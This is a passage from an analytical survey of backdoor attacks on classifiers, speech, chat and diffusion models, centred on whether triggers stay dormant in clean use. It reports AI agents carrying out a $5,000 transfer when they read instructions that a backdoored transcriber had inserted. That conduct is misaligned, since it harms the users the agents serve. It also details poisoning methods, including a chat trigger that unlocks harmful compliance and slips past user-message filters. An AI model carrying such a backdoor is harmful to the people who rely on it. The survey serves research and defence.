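# Backdoors in generative and multimodal models: the assumption that triggers stay dormant in clean use

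## What a backdoor is and how it is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains or edits into a machine-learning model and that should appear only when the input contains a chosen signal. The textbook case is a road-sign classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a label. It labels ordinary stop signs correctly but returns "speed limit" when a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. A car that relied on that label could drive through the junction without stopping. The sticker is the *trigger*, and returning "speed limit" is the *target behaviour*, which is whatever the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present.

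Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built this classifier. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists their attack as the first backdoor attack made through training data, alongside one that Chen and colleagues developed at the same time. *BadNets* addressed the risk of outsourcing. Training a large network took weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud provider to do it, or downloaded a finished network and adapted it. A careful customer would test the network on held-back images and accept it if it was accurate enough. An attacker who trains the network therefore has to make it pass that test and still control its output whenever the trigger appears.

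### Poisoned training data

The road-sign experiments used 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images and pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy. They labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit", then trained the network on the altered and unaltered images together.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Shape and lettering are enough to identify most stop signs, but the altered ones have a different label, and only the sticker distinguishes them. The network fits both groups by classifying signs by their shape and lettering unless the sticker is present. Two networks, one for signs and one for stickers, with a switch between them would have the same effect, but the attacker achieves it in a single network of ordinary design. When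 Gu and colleagues compared activity in a late layer of a backdoored sign network, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

The attack depends heavily on the wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) tried pasting the trigger only onto images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label stayed correct. This version mostly failed, succeeding more than half the time for only one class even at 25% poisoning. The model could already predict the label from the rest of the picture, so training put little weight on the trigger. But wrong labels also make the altered images easier to detect. With 100 altered images among 50,000, they ranked the training set by how badly a separate, trusted classifier fitted each image, and the worst 300 or so contained about 20 of the altered ones.

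Gu and colleagues trained one network for each of three triggers and compared them with an honestly trained network:

| Network | Average accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no trigger | Stop signs with trigger labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

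They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The authors called the networks' ordinary accuracy comparable because the averages were close. But the middle column shows that with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, while the average fell by about 3. All three backdoored networks do worse than the honest one on that class. The comparison includes only one honest network, so a lucky baseline could explain part of the gap, but a customer who looked only at the average would not have seen the gap.

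The backdoor also survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs, kept its image-processing layers and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. A clean counterpart scored 72.7% without the trigger and lost only 2.5 points with it.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) divides the number of altered examples by the size of the original dataset, while *NT-ML* (2025) divides it by the total number of clean and altered examples. The difference matters little when the rate is small, but rates vary by orders of magnitude between papers and are not always small. In the digit-recognition experiments in *BadNets*, raising the share of altered images made the backdoor more reliable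 but lowered accuracy on clean images, so the attacker has a reason to keep the rate low.

### Two test sets and two scores

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images in ten classes, one of which is "bird". An attacker pastes a small pattern onto 100 images from the other classes and relabels them "bird". The poisoning rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

After training, a tester takes 1,000 new images, 100 from each class, and uses them unmodified as the clean test set. If the backdoored model labels 930 of them correctly, its *clean performance* is 93%. Suppose a model trained on the unaltered data labels 935 correctly. On this measure, the backdoor has lowered performance by half a percentage point.

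For the triggered test set the tester removes the 100 birds and pastes the pattern onto the remaining 900 images. The model labels 873 of these "bird". The *attack success rate* is 873 / 900, or 97%. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger and $y_t$ for the target label, the two scores are

$$\text{clean performance} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

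The condition after the bar excludes the birds. Tsipras and colleagues define the score this way, and it has become common practice. If the birds were included, a model without a backdoor that labels 95 of the 100 birds correctly would have an attack success rate of at least 9.5%, because those correct labels would count as successful attacks.

A model with no backdoor still misclassifies some images as the target label, so a backdoor's success rate should be compared with that error rate rather than with zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measures this baseline by training on entirely correct labels and then testing on triggered images. The baseline is 0.1% for an attack meant to make trucks be classified as deer, and 6.1% for one meant to make dogs be classified as cats. A reported success rate of 6% would therefore indicate a weak backdoor in the truck attack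 but no backdoor in the dog attack.

Papers also differ in how they average success rates. *Checkerboard* (2026) computes a rate for each original class and then averages the rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Pooling all the images, as in the bird example, gives common classes more weight. A success rate close to 100% is also partly a design choice. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), attackers in the research literature have typically aimed for the highest rate they could get, and this has shaped the defences too.

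### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues contrast their stop-sign sticker, which triggers a backdoor, with the work of Evtimov and colleagues, who designed sticker patterns that made an untampered network misclassify the sign. An adversarial attacker has to find a pattern that exploits a flaw the network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick almost any pattern and train the flaw into the network.

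Whether backdoors or adversarial examples are the more serious threat is debatable. Some adversarial patterns work on nearly any image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) point out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that a pixel-pattern backdoor achieves the same effect but requires the attacker to alter the model as well as the input. Gu and colleagues stress that a backdoor's trigger can be inconspicuous, and that a defense that stopped adversarial examples would probably leave backdoors in place, because neural networks are meant to single out inputs by some property. Both points seem right, and which threat is more serious depends on whether the attacker can access the model.

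Poisoning can also aim simply to make a model perform badly. In the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker gives training examples wrong labels without adding a trigger. NIST notes that such attacks usually lower standard performance measures because the damage is large and general. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping with backdoor poisoning, using accuracy and related scores for both and attack success rate for the backdoor alone. Computing that rate requires a test set containing the trigger, which a customer who does not know the trigger cannot make.

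NIST also describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. This description fits triggers such as stickers and pixel patterns, but not what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is something that already appears in ordinary inputs. One of their examples is a model that classifies every review containing a certain name as positive. The attacker doesn't have to alter any reviews, because people will write the name on their own.

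### Models without a single right answer

Both scores are easy to apply to a language model when its task has checkable answers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. The trigger was a short phrase at the start of the question, and the target behaviour was to agree with the user's wrong suggestion. Clean performance, the share of questions without the phrase answered correctly, was about 88%, and a working backdoor had an attack success rate near 100%. "Correct" is harder to define for the models below.

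A *diffusion model* makes images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt. The same prompt gives a different picture for every sample of noise, and many of those pictures would be acceptable. Checking for normal behaviour therefore means comparing a large batch of pictures with the output of a model without a backdoor, looking at their quality, their variety and how well they match their prompts. A trigger can be in the prompt or in the starting noise.

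A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image and some text and, in the most familiar kind, returns text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about the image. Testers score a caption by its overlap with reference captions, which allows for a target behaviour that is only part of the output. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) trained three VLMs to insert a fixed piece of the attacker's text into an otherwise sensible caption whenever the image carried a faint, spread-out alteration. The researchers removed that text before scoring the rest of the caption. The attack success rate depended heavily on the images. For LLaVA, one of the three models, it was 98.4% on one collection of captioned photographs and 54.5% on another.

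A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) controls a robot. It takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and often the robot's state, such as its joint positions, and returns the next movements, repeating this until the task is over. A cup can reach a shelf by many paths, so the natural measure of normal behaviour is the share of attempts in which it gets there. A robot that has become slower or rougher can still put every cup on the shelf, so this measure can miss changes like these.

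### The dormancy assumption

Researchers usually describe the threat on the assumption that a backdoor does nothing in *clean use*, meaning use on inputs into which nobody has deliberately placed the trigger. Under this assumption, called *dormancy*, the user gets what a model without the backdoor would have given until the attacker, or someone else who has learned the trigger, chooses to use it. Prodhan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, state dormancy as a requirement on the attack, saying that the backdoor "should remain dormant for clean inputs".

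Neither of the two standard scores measures whether a trigger stays dormant in clean use. The attack success rate covers only triggered inputs. Prodhan and colleagues report the quality of their models' captions on clean images, but in the results for their own attack they leave blank the success rate on those images, which would show how often the attacker's text appears without the trigger. Clean performance is a closer measure, but it doesn't separate ordinary errors from cases where the backdoor activates without its trigger. In the bird example, the backdoored model made five more mistakes than the model without the backdoor. Those could be ordinary errors, or they could be pictures of other things that the model labeled "bird" without the trigger pattern, and the score would be 93% either way.

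## The assumptions in a backdoor threat model

Researchers usually define a backdoored model by two equations:

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(G(x, t)) = y^*.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer for an ordinary input $x$, $G$ puts the trigger $t$ into the input, and $y^*$ is the target behaviour.

The right-hand equation describes the attack, and the attack success rate measures how often that equation holds. The target can vary with the input. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes "all-to-all" attacks, in which the trigger permutes the labels. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) also allows the target to be a slightly modified version of the model's normal output.

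No real model answers every input correctly, so the left-hand equation, which dormancy is supposed to come from, is never exactly true. Several weaker versions are possible, and they are not equivalent.

### What the left-hand equation can mean

Let $f_0$ be the model that the same training would have produced without the backdoor. On inputs that do not contain the trigger, the equation could stand for any of these claims:

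- $f$ is correct about as often as $f_0$, so average performance is preserved.
- $f$ produces the target behaviour no more often than $f_0$ does, so only the trigger activates the backdoor.
- $f$ gives the same output as $f_0$, right or wrong, so the backdoor has no side effects.

If the outputs are all the same, the other two claims follow. But equal accuracy guarantees very little. Two models that are each 93% accurate can disagree on up to 14% of inputs, because they may make their mistakes on different ones.

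Experiments on speech recognition show that some of these claims can hold while others fail. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained models to replace a transcript with "I am hacked" whenever a particular person spoke. They then tested the models on recordings of other people, from collections not used in training. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

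| Model | Recordings | Word error rate before | Word error rate after | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | FLEURS | 6.69% | 13.24% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | VoxPopuli | 12.88% | 10.44% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | FLEURS | 9.90% | 26.32% | 19.46% |

Whisper's error rate nearly doubled even though its backdoor never activated without the trigger. On VoxPopuli, Qwen transcribed better than before but returned "I am hacked" for about 1 recording in 500, a rate that varied widely between training runs. A tester who looked only at average performance would have passed the model there. On FLEURS, all three claims failed.

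These figures compare each backdoored model with the original model, which had not had the extra training and so isn't quite $f_0$. The same extra training on clean transcripts might also have improved results on some recordings and worsened them on others, so the backdoor may not be responsible for the whole change in word error rate. The false activations are easier to attribute to the backdoor, since we wouldn't expect a model trained on clean transcripts to write "I am hacked".

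The threat model also assumes that the trigger is secret. Neither equation includes this assumption, and both can hold no matter how many people know the trigger. But the user is safe until the attacker acts only if nobody else can use the trigger first, and a buyer who knew the trigger could test for it and reject the model. A precise claim of secrecy would have to specify what someone looking for the trigger can use, such as the model's weights, the ability to send it inputs, or only guesses.

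### Where the trigger ends

The claim that only the trigger activates the backdoor depends on a clear line between inputs that contain the trigger and inputs that don't. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, describes two kinds of input that blur this line. Some contain variations of the trigger that still work. Others, which the report calls "side-effect inputs", contain no trigger but still show an effect of the backdoor.

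In the stop sign example, a slightly larger sticker, or one photographed at an angle, is a variation that works if the network still outputs "speed limit". The attacker wants such variations to work because a camera on a moving car never records the sticker the same way twice. A warning sign with no sticker is a side-effect input if the network labels it "speed limit" because of what it learned from the poisoned images. Side-effect inputs don't benefit the attacker, and they risk exposing the attack.

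If a backdoor activates on both a larger yellow square sticker than the one used in training and a bare sign, a tester who defines the trigger as one exact pattern would count both as false activations. If the definition includes every yellow square, the larger sticker counts as a successful attack and only the bare sign is a false activation. The same model can therefore have different false activation rates depending on how the tester defines the trigger.

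Side-effect inputs are also hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes. Reese and colleagues point out that when a network consistently misclassifies one category, the cause may be a backdoor or just bad training. Such false alarms were a major problem for the detection methods that TrojAI tested, so the program's evaluators made their test models as accurate as they could. They built 19,264 models for the test rounds, about half of them with backdoors, and set aside some 28,000 more that were surplus or not accurate enough. This selection made sense for testing detectors, but it partly explains the models' good performance on clean inputs, so the TrojAI collection can't show how often an attacker would fail to preserve that performance.

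### How much a rare trigger costs

If a backdoor did nothing without its trigger, its effect on accuracy would depend on how often the trigger appeared by accident. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on this effect. The paper's models predict molecular properties, and the trigger is a small group of atoms attached to the molecule, but the proof does not depend on chemistry.

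Write $z(x) = 1$ if the input contains the trigger and $z(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. An ideal backdoored model gives the target answer whenever the trigger is present and otherwise copies $f_0$:

$$f_{\text{bd}}(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } z(x) = 1, \\ f_0(x) & \text{if } z(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

When the trigger is absent, the two models make the same mistakes. When it is present and the target happens to be the correct answer, the backdoored model is right. The backdoor can therefore add an error only when the trigger is present and the correct answer is something else. Averaging over all clean inputs gives

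$$\Pr[f_{\text{bd}}(x) \neq y] \;\le\; \Pr[f_0(x) \neq y] + \Pr[z(x) = 1,\ y \neq y^*].$$

The actual increase in error can be smaller, because $f_0$ may already get some of those inputs wrong. Accuracy can even rise slightly if the backdoor corrects $f_0$'s mistakes on inputs whose right answer is the target.

Suppose the trigger appears by chance in 1 of every 10,000 prompts. The backdoor then lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, for example from 93% to 92.99%. No ordinary test would detect this. With 10,000 test prompts, sampling error alone moves the measured accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, and there is a 37% chance that no prompt contains the trigger. But a service that handles 10 million prompts will receive the trigger about 1,000 times, and an ideal backdoor activates every time. The harm depends on the target behaviour. A bank transfer to a stranger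 is much more serious than a wrong film rating, but the accuracy score counts each as one error.

The bound does not cover side effects, because the ideal model has none by definition. Nguyen and colleagues' results show how far a real model can depart from the ideal. On BBBP, a task of predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, their standard network scored 86.3% without an attack and 81.1% with the backdoor. The bound would allow this fall of 5.3 points if at least 5.3% of the test molecules contained the trigger and had a different correct answer.

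Most of the standard network's loss of accuracy probably came from changed behaviour on molecules without the trigger. The researchers attacked four other network designs on the same task, using a method of choosing triggers that does not depend on the network. Accuracy fell by less than three quarters of a point in each, although the backdoor worked on 82% to 87% of triggered molecules. If the trigger had been common in the test molecules, those networks should have lost several points too.

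### What the attacker controls

How closely an attacker can approach the ideal depends on what they control. In the most limited case, they control only some of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker can add or change a small share of the molecular records, but can't see the model, its weights or the training code. The developer may also discard records before training. When the researchers rejected chemically invalid or inconsistent records, only 5% to 26% of the altered records from four earlier attacks got through. If 10% of the records are altered and a tenth of those pass this filter, about 1.1% of the data that reaches the model is poisoned. The filter didn't stop an attack designed to produce valid molecules, and that attack succeeded on 69% to 99% of triggered molecules, depending on the task.

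In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant across these models. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text. Under that assumption, the largest training set would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. The number needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

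The poisoning rate is a poor guide to how hard an attack is, at least for text, because a tiny percentage of a huge training set can still be enough documents to plant a backdoor. The experiments covered text models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't show that the same is true of larger models, or of models that generate images or control robots.

Backdooring a model through fine-tuning can take very few poisoned examples. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on 1,000 conversations each. In 50 of the 1,000, a trigger word preceded a harmful request and the model complied. Attack success rates ranged from 84% to 100%. They call this a 5% poisoning rate, but they paired the triggered conversations with matching ones in which the word was missing and the model refused. An attacker would have to supply both kinds, which together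 make up closer to 10% of the data.

An attacker who runs the whole training process can also choose how the model learns. Krčo and colleagues trained their speech backdoor in two ways with the same number of steps, one of which began with a stage that made it easier for the model to tell speakers apart. The success rate was about the same with the extra stage (84%) as without it (85%), but the stage made the backdoor less noticeable in ordinary use. The word error rate on ordinary recordings was 4.2% instead of 5.4%, and the false activation rate was zero instead of 2.5%. Someone who can only contribute data cannot add such a stage.

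Other attackers change the weights of a trained model. According to *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, they don't need the original training data, because they can use the model to generate substitute inputs for retraining.

An attacker can also publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, for other people to download. The attacker may have full control of the model until someone else retrains it, but whether the backdoor remains then depends on what that person does. The stop-sign backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, while Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean speech removed theirs.

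In TrojAI's threat model, a buyer receives a model from an outside supplier and has to check it without having seen the training. Reese and colleagues add that training a model in-house doesn't remove the danger, because no developer can check every example in a data set collected from the web.

### Who supplies the trigger

The notation $G(x, t)$ suggests that somebody adds the trigger to a clean input, as with a sticker on a stop sign. In that case, the attacker or an accomplice has to be there when the model is in use, and if nobody places the trigger, it will be absent except by coincidence. "Clean use" and "trigger absent" then mean nearly the same thing.

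But a trigger can also be something already present in the scene or text the model is given, and the source-code survey's definition of a trigger allows for this. One of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's semantic backdoors, for example, activates when a review contains a certain name. Someone who writes an honest review containing that name isn't attacking the model, so the trigger can appear in clean use.

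For these backdoors, the left-hand equation is false on some clean inputs, as the attacker intends. The model may still behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, but it does not always behave normally in clean use, and the bound above only limits how often it behaves abnormally.

A chat model can produce its own trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the trigger is the word "dormant" in one of the model's earlier answers. An attacker can ask about volcanoes or unused bank accounts until the word comes up and then make a harmful request, which the model fulfils instead of refusing. The attacker's messages do not contain the trigger, so a filter that inspects only the user's messages will not find it.

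Ordinary users also use the word "dormant", for example when they ask about volcanoes. Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because it is rare, and measured how often it appears in three collections of chat conversations. It occurred in 0.02% of the exchanges in one collection and in 0.19% of the English exchanges in another, called WildChat. At the higher rate, about 19,000 of every 10 million exchanges would contain the word, although in some of them it may be only in the user's message. In most of these nothing would go wrong, because the model still answered harmless follow-up questions normally at least 97% of the time. The backdoor matters when a user whose conversation contains the word then asks for something the model should refuse, which can happen without an attacker.

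The trigger may also be less precise than a single word. One version of the chat model Gemma refused 83% of harmful requests when the opening question failed to produce the word "dormant", compared with 99% after an unrelated conversation. The test was small, but the difference suggests that the opening question partly activated the backdoor even without the word.

In the speech attack, the user supplies the trigger just by speaking. Krčo and colleagues' attacker tampers with the model during fine-tuning but has no access to its inputs afterward. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose recordings were publicly available. The backdoored Whisper model returned "I am hacked" for 90.2% of new recordings of her voice. In another version, it ended the transcripts of 93.2% of her recordings with an instruction to transfer $5,000. When the researchers passed some of these transcripts to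 four AI agents with access to a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

This trigger can be rare or common, depending on whose recordings one counts. One person's voice is extremely rare across all the users of a popular transcription service, so the bound correctly implies that average accuracy will hardly change, but nearly every recording on that person's own phone contains the trigger. Krčo and colleagues calculate the false activation rate only from other people's recordings, which gave 1.7% for Whisper on their main test. For the target, talking normally into her own device is clean use, and the backdoor activates 90.2% of the time when she does so, which the researchers count as attack success.

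## Backdoors in image-generating diffusion models

The first backdoor attacks on diffusion models, in 2022 and 2023, put the trigger either in the starting noise or in the prompt. The software draws the noise from a known distribution, so we can calculate how often a noise trigger would appear by accident in clean use. We can't calculate this for a prompt trigger, because people write the prompts.

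### The denoising loss

Training takes a picture $x_0$, picks a random step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_t$ ranges from an almost untouched picture to almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$, the step and the prompt $c$, and has to predict the noise. Its loss, in the form given by Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, is the average squared error of that prediction:

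$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 .$$

To make a new picture, a program called the sampler draws each number in $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time.

A diffusion model that takes no prompts has only noise as input and no labels for an attacker to falsify, so the earliest attackers changed the noising process.

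### Triggers in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced an attack called BadDiffusion. The attacker trains or fine-tunes the model and controls both the data and the loss. As in *BadNets*, the user accepts the finished model if it tests well, in this case on image quality.

*TooBad* (2026), a later attack of the same kind, uses a formula that covers BadDiffusion and its successors:

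$$\hat{x}_t = a(t)\,\hat{x}_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,\delta .$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the picture the attacker wants, $\delta$ is the trigger, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight each term at step $t$. By the last step the attacker's picture has faded, leaving noise shifted towards the trigger. A network trained to reverse this process turns such noise into the attacker's picture.

The attacker trains this way on only part of the data. The rest uses the ordinary denoising loss, which is the term meant to preserve clean output. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same reason for keeping most of the training ordinary.

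Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model that generates celebrity faces so that it produced a picture of a cat when the input noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. A poisoning rate of 20% was enough, and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, 5% was enough in most settings. With clean noise, the backdoored models often scored better than the original model on FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better). Their extra training may explain the improvement.

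Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, added the missing comparison with a model fine-tuned for the same amount of time without a backdoor. That fine-tuning raised the FID of their CIFAR-10 model from 3.18 to 4.60. The backdoored versions scored between 4.59 and 4.81, so nearly all the loss of quality came from fine-tuning. They also widened the choice of target. Triggered noise could produce one fixed picture, any picture from a class in the training data, such as horses, or any picture from a class outside it, such as handwritten eights. A classifier recognised more than 99% of the eights generated with the standard sampler.

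These backdoors turned out to depend on the sampler, and users often replace the standard sampler with a faster one. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) adapted the attack to several faster samplers and compared its method with BadDiffusion's on four of them, using a stop sign as the trigger. The average squared error between the output and the attacker's picture was 0.13 to 0.24 for BadDiffusion, so the attack failed, and below 0.001 for VillanDiffusion. Their FIDs differed by less than one point, so a user who measured only clean quality could not have told which model had a working backdoor.

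Chou and colleagues also found that BadDiffusion stopped working when the sampler clipped values to the valid pixel range at every step. The triggered noise no longer produced the attacker's picture, while clean quality stayed about the same.

### How often clean noise would pass for the trigger

In BadDiffusion, clean starting noise comes from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and triggered noise from $\mathcal{N}(g, I)$, the same distribution with its mean shifted by the trigger $g$. Suppose $g$ has length 10. The best way to tell the two apart is to measure how far a sample lies in the direction of $g$. Clean samples are centred on 0 along that line and triggered ones on 10, both with standard deviation 1, so an ideal separator puts the boundary at 5. The probability that clean noise falls on the wrong side is

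$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2}\right) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9\times10^{-7},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. That is about 3 in 10 million, and triggered noise passes for clean equally often. A service that made 10 million pictures would expect about three accidental activations.

A shift of length 10 can be faint. Moving each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.18 standard deviations produces a shift of this length, as does moving 100 of them by one standard deviation each. The error rises quickly as the shift gets shorter, reaching 2.3% at length 4.

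The calculation assumes that:

- the sampler really draws standard Gaussian noise;
- the trigger moves the mean and leaves the spread alone;
- the two kinds of error count equally;
- the separator knows the trigger exactly.

TrojDiff doesn't satisfy the assumption about spread. Its triggered noise has the distribution $\mathcal{N}((1-\gamma)\delta,\ \gamma^2 I)$, with $\gamma = 0.6$ in the main experiments with a blended picture as the trigger. The triggered noise therefore varies less than clean noise, which makes the two easier to separate.

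A trained network also isn't an ideal separator. When Chen, Song and Li made the trigger fainter by raising $\gamma$ to 0.9, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 83.4%. They suggested that the network could no longer distinguish the two kinds of noise reliably. But with 3,072 numbers to measure, an ideal separator could use the difference in spread alone and make only about one mistake in 50,000 samples, so the noise itself did not make the failures unavoidable. The Gaussian calculation gives the lowest average error that any network could achieve, and a real network may do much worse.

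Ordinary testing also would not show whether triggers stay dormant in clean use. Chen, Song and Li generated 50,000 pictures to assess clean quality. At a false activation rate of 3 in 10 million, a batch of that size has only about a 1.4% chance of containing even one false activation.

### Triggers in the prompt

The text-to-image models of that period gave attackers a more natural place for a trigger, the prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting described the first backdoor attack on such a model in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022). They altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, and not the network that generates the image. One of their triggers was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin one. A prompt containing it produced a picture of something other than what the prompt described, or a picture with an added attribute.

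This attacker must control the encoder that the victim installs, but not the diffusion model's training or the sampler. The method trains a copy $E$ of the original encoder $E_0$. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, who build on it, write the objective as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(E(v), E_0(v))\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(E(v \oplus t), E_0(p^*))\big].$$

Here $v$ is an ordinary prompt, $v \oplus t$ is the same prompt with the trigger, $p^*$ is the prompt the attacker wants the model to follow, and $\cos$ measures how similar two encodings are. Minimising the second term makes the encoding of a triggered prompt similar to that of $p^*$, so the rest of the system processes it like $p^*$. The first term preserves clean output by keeping the new encoder's output on ordinary prompts close to the old encoder's. Because this term is an average over the prompts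 the attacker sampled, it doesn't rule out a large change on an unusual prompt.

An attacker can also put text triggers into the captions of training pictures. In BadT2I, a 2023 attack by Zhai and colleagues, fine-tuning on the altered captions trained Stable Diffusion to respond to the trigger in any prompt. According to Pan and colleagues, the attack needed a modified training objective as well as poisoned data. Earlier attacks generally changed the objective both to make the backdoor work and to preserve the quality of pictures generated without the trigger.

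### What each attack has to change

Pan and colleagues compared these attacks by what each one requires the attacker to alter. They wanted to know whether poisoned data alone could corrupt a diffusion model, as it had corrupted classifiers in *BadNets*, and included their own experiment in the comparison:

| Attack | Place of the trigger | Training data | Training objective | Sampling process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
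| BadDiffusion | Starting noise | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| TrojDiff | Starting noise | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| VillanDiffusion | Starting noise or prompt | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| BadT2I | Captions, then prompts | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Prompt, through the text encoder | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Pan and colleagues | Training pictures, with false captions | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |

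Backdoor attacks on diffusion models differ in how much they change. Rickrolling the Artist retrains the text encoder on altered prompts, and the attacker never needs the images used to train the diffusion model. In BadDiffusion, as Chou and colleagues point out, the sampler's steps stay the same and only its starting noise differs. TrojDiff uses a separate sampling procedure for triggered noise, with different arithmetic at each step.

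The last column matters because the threat model depends on a victim who uses the model normally. If someone downloads a BadDiffusion model and runs it with standard software, the software draws fresh Gaussian noise every time, so the backdoor will almost never activate. It stays dormant, but it also poses almost no danger to the victim. To activate the backdoor, somebody has to replace the noise, and for TrojDiff the sampling steps too. A person with that much control over the victim's software could make it return the attacker's picture without any backdoor.

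The attack is more plausible if a service lets customers supply their own starting noise, or if the model repairs damaged photographs. Chou and colleagues tested the repair case and found that a trigger in the photograph still produced the target. But the input in that case isn't pure noise, so the Gaussian calculation doesn't apply.

Pan and colleagues add that a defender could detect a shift in the mean of the noise fairly easily. In the example above, a shift spread evenly would bring the average of the 3,072 numbers to 0.18, ten times its normal sampling error, so a defender could notice the shift without knowing the trigger. If the shift affects only 100 numbers, the average moves by less than two sampling errors, and the defender would need several samples or a better test.

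Attacks through the prompt need no such interference, because the victim runs the usual software and the trigger is in the prompt itself. Chen, Jeong and colleagues mention that users copy prompts from untrusted sources, and that prompt-rewriting tools could insert a rare character.

The chance that a trigger appears by accident can be calculated for noise but not for prompts. The sampler's designers chose the distribution of the noise, and it is the same for every user. Prompts depend on people's languages, interests and habits, which vary and change, so no formula gives the probability of a sentence. Researchers can count how often a trigger occurs in a collection of past prompts, but the answer depends on the collection. The word "dormant", the trigger in Zhang and colleagues' attack on chat models, was about ten times as common in one set of conversations as in another. A Cyrillic "о"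 is very rare in English prompts and appears in almost every Russian one. Even a perfect count of the trigger would not show how often the backdoor activates, because no one knows which other prompts also activate it.

### Editing the weights that link text to image

In Stable Diffusion, the image-generating network receives the encoded prompt through its cross-attention layers. Two weight matrices in each layer turn the encoded text into "keys", which determine how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word, and "values", which determine what the word contributes. EvilEdit, published in 2024, put a backdoor into these matrices by solving an equation instead of training on poisoned examples. The attacker needs access to the weights but no training data, and the victim generates images as usual.

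Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *REDEditing*, describe EvilEdit's objective, which with a weighting factor $\lambda$ is

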